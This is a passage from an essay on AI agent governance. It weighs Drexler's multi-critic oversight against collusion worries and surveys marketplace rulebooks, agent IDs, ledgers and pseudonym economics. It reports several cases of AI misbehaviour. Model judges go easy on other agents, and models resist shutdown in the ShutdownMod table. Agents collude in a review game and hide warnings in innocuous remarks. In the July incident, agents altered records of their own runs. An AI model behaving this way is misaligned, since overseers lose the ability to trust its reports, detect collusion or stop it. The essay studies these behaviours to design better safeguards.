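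Prompts can exaggerate this kind of behaviour. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that much of the earlier evidence of models resisting their own shutdown came from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that emphasis, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the research on AI agents protecting other agents, said her team's prompts contained no such wording.

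Song's team did not know why the models did this. According to Fortune (2026), the team suggested that the models might avoid anything that seems to harm another agent, or might show a kind of "AI solidarity". The solidarity explanation now looks less likely. Independent researchers repeated the experiments and, for four models, replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

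These models seem to be lenient judges rather than members of an alliance. An operator can't rely on them either way, but leniency may be easier to fix. Teachers often mark exams without knowing whose paper they have or what will happen to a student who fails. An operator could likewise hide the consequences of a low score from an AI judge, which fits Drexler's advice to give each system only the information it needs.

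The repeat experiments confirmed that models protect another agent more when they have a good history with it, but the exact rates are unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it reran the same test on that model, possibly because Google had changed it. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

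The results don't refute Drexler, because the experiments did not meet most of his conditions. A single judge had no rival to expose it, and it knew both its history with the other agent and the consequences of a low score. The effect of that history supports his advice to remove such information. But the set-up resembles what companies are starting to build. Kahn notes that many are adopting systems in which one agent manages or assesses another, and such an agent could easily learn the same things from a company's files.

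### How much models differ

Buying the auditor from a different developer may not be enough, since models from all six developers protected other agents. In the review game, collusion often returned even when the newcomer was built on a different model. Using copies of the same model is probably worse, as the mass cooperation in the July incident suggests.

Models can also rate their own behaviour too leniently. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found this by comparing the scores models gave themselves with scores from three other models. Its final ratings therefore left out each model's judgement of its own runs. A company that uses one model both to do a job and to check it can't leave out that judgement, because it has no other model's rating to rely on.

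Models also differ greatly from one another. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of half-finished tasks and gave the records to seven models, each from a different developer. It tested whether models accept their own shutdown, not whether they protect other models. In the main version, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The table shows results for tasks done by typing commands into a computer.

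| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request hidden in a file or search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
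| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Drexler's plan needs differences like these, because a mixed group of models is less likely to fail all at once. But models that respond differently to a request to stop might still make the same excuses for another AI agent.

The results also matter for any plan that lets one AI system stop another. When models couldn't check where a stop request came from, those that obeyed genuine requests most often tended to obey fake ones too. A signature helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stop. In tests based on recorded sessions with real software developers, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

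Biyani and colleagues warn that results from a few scenarios may not apply elsewhere. Qwen failed to stop in 11.7% of tests on the command-line tasks but only 0.9% of tests on a set of software repairs. The same caution applies to the experiments on protecting other agents, which used six scenarios at one fictional company.

### Evidence that would count

A fair test of Drexler's argument would have to meet his conditions. Researchers could plant known faults in some work and give it to critics from several developers. The critics would keep no memory and have no contact with each other. They would earn rewards for finding faults and wouldn't know what their reports might lead to. If Drexler is right, adding critics should sharply reduce the number of faults that everyone misses. Removing the conditions one at a time would show which of them matter.

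Suppose two AI critics each miss 20 of 100 planted faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four faults should escape both. If 15 do, the second critic adds much less protection than it seems to. The critics could be shielding the system they are checking, or they could both find the same faults difficult. To tell which, researchers could plant equally difficult faults and vary whether the critics know that a report would shut the system down. If the critics miss more faults when they know this, they are probably shielding it.

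Yudkowsky's position would look stronger if critics from different developers kept silent about the same faults even without contact, memory or knowledge of the consequences, and stronger still if this became more common as models improved. The evidence so far is mixed. When the independent researchers tested five sizes of one Qwen model, the smaller versions generally protected other agents more, though not consistently. But in the review game, agents had more to gain from colluding as they became better at their tasks.

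No experiment on today's models can settle what systems far more intelligent than people would do. Karnofsky himself warns that AI systems might one day coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, and that safety methods could then fail without anyone noticing. Developers would therefore need to repeat these tests on each new generation of models and look for a trend. If well-separated critics began to miss the same faults more often, developers would have reason to stop relying on them before a serious failure.

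## Whether to build institutions step by step or design them in advance

One way to build an institution step by step is to test each new generation of models and drop the checks that fail. People built most of their defences against collusion and deception this way, including the trading pauses introduced after the 2010 flash crash. The alternative is to set some rules before agents are widespread, so that people don't have to learn from a disaster which rules were missing.

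### The case for steps

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic defence of gradual change in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "piecemeal" reform, which tackles one pressing evil at a time, with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. If a government introduces unemployment insurance, for example, it can see whether the policy helps and repair it if it doesn't. When a government changes everything at once, it can't tell which change caused which result, and it is usually too committed to its plan to admit failure.

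Popper accepted that someone has to design institutions such as insurance schemes. But he thought people know too little to get them right the first time, so they should keep their mistakes small enough to notice and reverse.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that manage fisheries, forests and irrigation themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. Their cooperative spent more than ten years experimenting with a solution. Each September, the fishers list the spots and draw lots for them. Every boat then moves one spot east each day until January, and one spot west each day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. The rule takes almost no effort to enforce, because a fisher who finds another boat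 at a good spot on their turn will complain loudly. Ostrom doubted that government officials could have written such rules without working in the area full time.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually let the people affected change the rules, and that penalties started mild and grew for repeat offenders. The simulated marketplace's penalties also started mild, with warnings before fines, but the firms in it couldn't change the rules. Ostrom also found that successful communities knew exactly who belonged to them. This is much harder with AI agents, which may exist for only an afternoon, than with the fishers at Alanya, who recognise each other's boats and expect to meet again next year.

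### Letting AI agents into existing institutions

Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, extends this reasoning to AI. It describes civilisation as a kind of superintelligence that already serves human interests fairly well, because it combines the knowledge of many specialists through trade and other voluntary cooperation. People could admit AI agents to this system as new participants instead of trying to build a single all-powerful AI with the right values. An agent that is small compared with everyone else needs their cooperation, so it has a reason to support the rules that make cooperation possible.

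The model is again the US Constitution, which also gives officials only the power their jobs require. Its checks slow government down, but Foresight Institute counts this as an advantage, because the framers mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, and avoiding the worst outcomes of AI would also be a great achievement. The institute thinks people may have to "grow into" the institutions that AI agents require, since nobody can yet plan them in detail.

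According to the chapter, one difficulty is that a contract can't cover every situation. People fill the gaps partly because they feel shame or fear that nobody will hire them again, and agents may have neither motive. Agents can also hide messages in harmless-sounding remarks. In one experiment, an AI adviser had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to disclose, though it could discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and another AI understood the warning.

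Agents might also keep promises better than people do. If Alice and Bob use agents whose code is public, each can check that the other's agent will hand over its half of a project once it receives the first half. But colluding agents could use the same method to check each other's promises.

One reviewer of the book doubts the comparison with the Constitution, arguing that the Constitution works only because politicians find it hard to collude, whereas AI agents will probably cooperate with each other more easily than with people. The reviewer compares people's future position to that of cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them and pay their vets but have no say when humans organise to have them neutered. Agents could likewise keep each other in check while people have no say in what the agents agree to. The reviewer gave a 50% chance that safeguards like Drexler's would give people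 enough time to find something more stable.

Another critic compares people to orangutans, which haven't benefited from voluntary cooperation as humans have. Orangutans can do things humans can't, but they are poor at taking part in human society. Foresight Institute answers that a party that is better at everything still gains by specialising and trading for the rest. That is sound economics, but the gain can be tiny. If an agent can translate a page for a tenth of a cent, a human translator can't charge much more.

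The same critic points out that people make predictable mistakes about what is good for them, so a voluntary deal with a much cleverer agent could leave them worse off. To prevent such deals, someone would have to know which deals are good for people, and voluntary cooperation was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

These objections are mostly about agents far more capable than today's, and they don't rule out gradual reform in the meantime. They do show that Popper's argument depends on having the power to change institutions. A government can repair a bad insurance scheme only while it has that power, and people would need to keep it over institutions that include AI agents.

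### The case for designing in advance

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, the 1982 standard for sending email let anyone put any sender's address on a message, which did little harm while most users were researchers. By the time spam and fraud made the flaw obvious, mail servers all over the world relied on the standard. Engineers added ways to verify senders in the 2000s, but Google and Yahoo only began requiring them from bulk senders in 2024.

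Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, see a similar pattern in AI. They cite a mapping of AI rules which found that regulators concentrate on systems already in use, by which point developers have made design choices that are hard to undo.

Speed makes the dilemma worse. Anthropic warns that current institutions are built on the assumption that human-speed oversight is enough, and that interactions between agents may outnumber those between people before anyone understands what makes agent interactions go well. Unless people work this out deliberately and early, Anthropic expects them to discover it "in production", meaning in live systems that people already depend on. The warning is reasonable, though Anthropic is also one of the companies that decide how soon agents interact on that scale.

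Suppose a regulator needs a year to notice and ban a new trick, and agents need a week to find another. The bans then stop the agents for about one week in 52. A regulator twice as fast would still be behind for about 25 weeks out of 26. A rule that doesn't depend on the particular trick would work better, such as a requirement that every agent have an owner who is responsible for what it does.

Like Popper, Collingridge thought people couldn't foresee enough to plan everything early and do it well, so he recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because people who favour gradual reform can accept some advance design if its purpose is to make later corrections possible.

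### Names, records and someone to sue

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a marketplace for AI agents with many of its safeguards built in from the start. They worry that a group of ordinary agents could together gain abilities that none has alone. The marketplace would be partly sealed off from the internet and the financial system. To enter, an agent would need a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity, as would any agents it created.

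When the agents in the July incident began signing their messages, they invented something similar to the identifiers Tomašev and colleagues want, but the signatures led only to other agents rather than to a person or company.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of tracing an agent to a person into checking who the person is and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. A car's number plate lets the police find the driver without telling other motorists who it is, and a trusted intermediary could similarly hold the names of agents' owners until, say, a court needed one. Chan and colleagues would also give each running copy of an agent its own ID, because copies of one model can have different users and behave differently. If an agent split a harmful job among several helpers it had created, an investigator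 could use their IDs to trace the job back to it.

The marketplace would record transactions and decisions in a permanent ledger, like the log in the simulated marketplace. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Altering an old entry would change its fingerprint, so it would no longer match the copy in the next entry. A cheat could rewrite every later entry too, but anyone else who had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint could detect the change.

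A ledger like this can't prove that an entry was true when someone made it, or that nothing is missing. The agents in the July incident had altered parts of the records of their own runs, so the marketplace's system should write the entries and keep them where the agents can't change them.

Liability is harder because many agents may contribute to one harmful result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law and treating a group of agents as a single body, much as someone injured by a faulty product can sue the manufacturer without finding out which employee made the mistake. But unlike a manufacturer, a group of a few hundred agents that met on a message board and belong to different owners has no assets or address.

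Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require an agent to pay a deposit before it takes on high-risk work. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Owners would also need insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents. These measures provide some money for victims, but they give the AI overseer a lot of power. The overseer would have to be much harder to fool than the AI analysts that read the July transcripts.

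### A rulebook outside the agents

In a theoretical companion to their marketplace experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that checking an institution is easier than checking the agents in it. Agents that are safe individually may collude when they meet, so an inspector would have to examine every pair. The 1,200 or so agents on the July message board form about 719,000 pairs. An inspector would have to examine a rulebook only once, though someone would then have to keep track of each agent's standing.

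This comparison understates the work of checking the rulebook. The examiner has to confirm that each penalty is larger than what an agent could gain by breaking the rule, and that gain changes when agents find new schemes or partners. The examiner would therefore have to recheck the rulebook regularly, which is still likely to be less work than inspecting every pair.

The rulebook's format comes from a "grammar of institutions" that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford. A full rule specifies who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and the penalty for breaking it. Without the penalty, it is only a norm, like an instruction in a prompt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues think that human institutions can rely partly on norms because people have consciences and reputations, but that institutions for AI agents need penalties.

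Ostrom, whose work this approach draws on, admired rules that users could revise. Here an outside designer writes the rulebook, and it stays fixed while the agents run. The designer could revise it between runs, and would probably need to. A rulebook with only two states, active and suspended, is easy to understand, but it imposes the same penalty for a small pricing anomaly as for a cartel. More states allow finer distinctions but make penalties harder to set and agents' behavior harder to predict.

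Their basic condition is that the penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the rule, by a wide margin if the authority catches only some offenders. The condition also assumes that the offender is still around to be penalized.

### Coming back under a new name

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied what happens when offenders can abandon their identities. They had internet marketplaces in mind, where a seller with a bad reputation could open a new account. An AI agent can switch identities even more easily.

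Suppose an agent makes 10 a week from honest work in a marketplace and could make an extra 50 at any time by cheating a customer. The marketplace catches every cheat and bans it from the following week. If the agent values next week's profit at 0.95 of this week's (the d of the repeated-game condition), a permanent ban costs it

10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 190.

Cheating therefore loses it 140 overall, and the ban works well.

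If the agent can return the next week under a new name that costs 1, the ban costs it less than 1, and it can cheat every week, making about 59 a week instead of 10. The marketplace can't fix this by making the ban harsher, because the agent never serves it. The agent loses only the cost of the ban or the price of a new name, whichever is smaller.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways of making new names expensive. In one, newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a reputation. For example, customers might give newcomers only small jobs, with nothing worth stealing, so that a newcomer makes 2 a week instead of 10. In the other, everyone pays an entry fee.

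| Rule | What a caught cheat loses | Does cheating for 50 pay? | What an honest newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, one name for life | 190 | No | 0 |
| Permanent ban, new name costs 1 | About 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Permanent ban, free names, seven weeks of small jobs | 46 | Yes | 48 |
| Permanent ban, free names, eight weeks of small jobs | 51 | No | 54 |
| Permanent ban, entry fee of 53 | Just over 50 | No | 53 |

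Both methods can stop the cheating, but they burden honest newcomers about as much as cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model of a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement produces much more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first, as long as new names are free. An entry fee lets customers trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps small sellers away. An agent that expected to make only 2 a week honestly would value that income at 40 in total, so it wouldn't pay 53 to enter.

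This is the best argument for lasting identities. If every agent has an owner and the ban applies to the owner, honest newcomers don't have to be penalized because other agents can disappear. However, an owner can often register a new company cheaply and start again. The identity check would have to identify the people behind the company, which banks already struggle to do when they look for money launderers.

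The fines in the simulated marketplace might have been much less effective if a firm that owed a 100% fine could return the next round with a clean record.

### Surveillance, exclusion and lock-in

A complete record of what agents do also shows what their users do. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. An employee who used an agent to send evidence of fraud to a journalist would have good reason to fear that the ledger would expose them. Leaked records could also help attackers choose targets, for example by revealing which agents handle large payments and which websites they visit. An attacker could then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

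Friedman and Resnick proposed names that people can get only once. An applicant proves her identity to an issuer, which approves a name for her without seeing it, much as one might sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer records the approval so that she can't get another. The marketplace can then ban that name for good without learning whose it is. This would make bans effective with little loss of privacy, but it wouldn't help a victim who wants compensation, because nobody can sue an unknown person. The scheme might suit an agent that posts product reviews better than one that moves money.

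Identity checks also keep out the hundreds of millions of people who have no official proof of who they are. Deposits, insurance and safety certificates are easier for a large company to afford than for a student with a good idea. Tomašev and colleagues accept that disclosure rules should be lighter for small developers. They also worry that safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive, so careless ones take their customers. They hope buyers will pay more for a certified agent.

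Buyers may be wrong to trust the certificate. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. In one study, websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it, probably because dishonest sites had more to gain from looking respectable.

Rules made early can also be hard to replace, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to them as well as to the technology they govern. The United States introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep track of workers' earnings. Banks and other businesses later adopted them to identify customers, and often treated knowing the number as proof of identity, although many other people might know it too. By the time identity theft made the mistake obvious, so many systems used the numbers that replacing them would have been very expensive. A hurried ID system for AI agents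 could become just as hard to replace.

A central directory of agents would also be very valuable to anyone who controlled it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful company or a group of agents might take it over and use it to disable the safeguards or turn them against others. The only solution they offer is to keep the people in charge accountable.

Finally, waiting for approval delays the benefits of a technology. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite the debate over American drug regulation after 1962, when critics claimed that stricter testing kept useful medicines from patients. Supporters of designing institutions in advance seldom count such losses, because the people affected rarely know what they missed.

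### Keeping the function and changing the form

Some positions between gradual reform and advance design start from what an institution does. One set of notes on preserving checks and balances suggests that their purpose is to keep the system as a whole kind and honest. The notes separate functions that people usually treat as one. Equals need rules and ways of enforcing them. Information has to travel both ways between the powerful and everyone else, and the powerful have to serve the people below them.

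Each function could survive in a new form. Citizens now vote, answer polls and write to their representatives. In future, each citizen might have an AI delegate that could explain their views in far more detail. Giving people their own capital or computing power might help them keep some influence if their labour is no longer worth much. According to the notes, social norms will probably matter less, and rules that AI systems verifiably follow will matter more.

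Comparing a reviewer's workload with what she can examine is a useful way to detect controls that exist only in form. A clerk who has to approve every payment has real control when she receives 20 an hour. If agents send her 2,000, she still has to approve each one but can't examine them all. She could regain some control by holding payments over a certain size and checking a random sample of the rest.

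The notes are less helpful for choosing between functions that conflict. For example, they mention mass surveillance and "enforcer drones" as possible ways to stop people building weapons of mass destruction. These measures might preserve enforcement between equals but destroy people's power to restrain their government.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would treat some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, with each able to check the others. They don't claim that AI systems are persons. They prefer several overlapping authorities to a single regulator, which leaves room for experiments. California and New York, for instance, already have different laws on pricing software, and other states can see which works better. But such experiments protect people less if agents can operate from wherever the rules are weakest.

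Chan and colleagues explain which of the measures they describe depend on others adopting them, though they don't rank the measures. A company can benefit from tools for stopping its own agents or undoing their actions even if nobody else uses them, but an agent ID is useless until other people's systems recognise it. Devices that let agents make binding commitments can wait until agents are able to negotiate complicated deals.

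They thought separate channels for agents might be urgent. A website could give agents their own entrance and close it if a malicious program began to spread among them. In 2025, agents had trouble using pages designed for people, so a simpler entrance would have attracted them. It becomes less attractive as agents learn to use ordinary pages. Websites may then have to make the ordinary entrance less convenient for agents, which is hard to do without annoying people.

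### What can wait

An authority can raise a fine that turns out to be too low, but it can't recover records that nobody kept. It therefore seems sensible to start keeping records now and settle the fines later. This distinction fits the cases fairly well, with some adjustments.

Investigators could reconstruct the flash crash from records that exchanges and trading firms had kept, even though no single database covered US share trading. The records had to exist before the crash, but a system for combining them could be built afterwards.

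A model can also be evidence, because investigators would need to run the research model again to learn why the agents in the July incident behaved as they did. OpenAI could reopen a model that it has locked away, but if it had deleted the model, nobody could run it again.

People may also forget to record what a market was like before sellers began using AI agents. A study of German petrol stations compared those that had adopted algorithmic pricing with those that hadn't to estimate how much it raised margins. If every seller in a market uses an agent, that comparison is impossible, and a regulator will struggle to say what a competitive price would be. Saving price and cost data from before the change is inexpensive and requires no new theory of collusion.

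Identity checks are easier to add late than the argument for advance design suggests. Email providers began verifying senders decades after the original standard, once a few large companies could refuse mail from senders who didn't comply. But IDs added later can't be used to trace earlier messages. The delay also left people exposed to fraud for years, which might be much more costly with agents that can spend money.

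Legislators can also sometimes impose liability after the fact. The Superfund law of 1980 made American companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped years earlier, even though courts usually can't punish people for something that was legal when they did it. But officials still had to find out who had dumped what, and the public often paid when the records were gone or the company no longer existed.

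The power to stop agents has to exist before an emergency. The Chicago exchange could pause trading during the flash crash because it had already built the mechanism, and nobody could have designed one in the few minutes available. The exact conditions that trigger a stop can be worked out later from experience, as they were for shares.

There is a good case for doing a few things early: keeping original records, preserving models, taking measurements before agents arrive, and setting up a way to stop the agents. Most fines, thresholds and definitions of collusion can develop step by step. Identifying agents' owners falls somewhere in between, and is most urgent where an agent could do serious harm and then disappear.

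Recording everything as a precaution is risky too. Keeping a record can be as irreversible as failing to keep one, because a leak cannot be undone. A marketplace could encrypt its records, let an intermediary open them only after an incident, and delete the contents of messages after a few years while keeping the IDs and times for longer. The remaining records would preserve evidence of which agents dealt with each other, but they would also show that an employee's agent had contacted a journalist.
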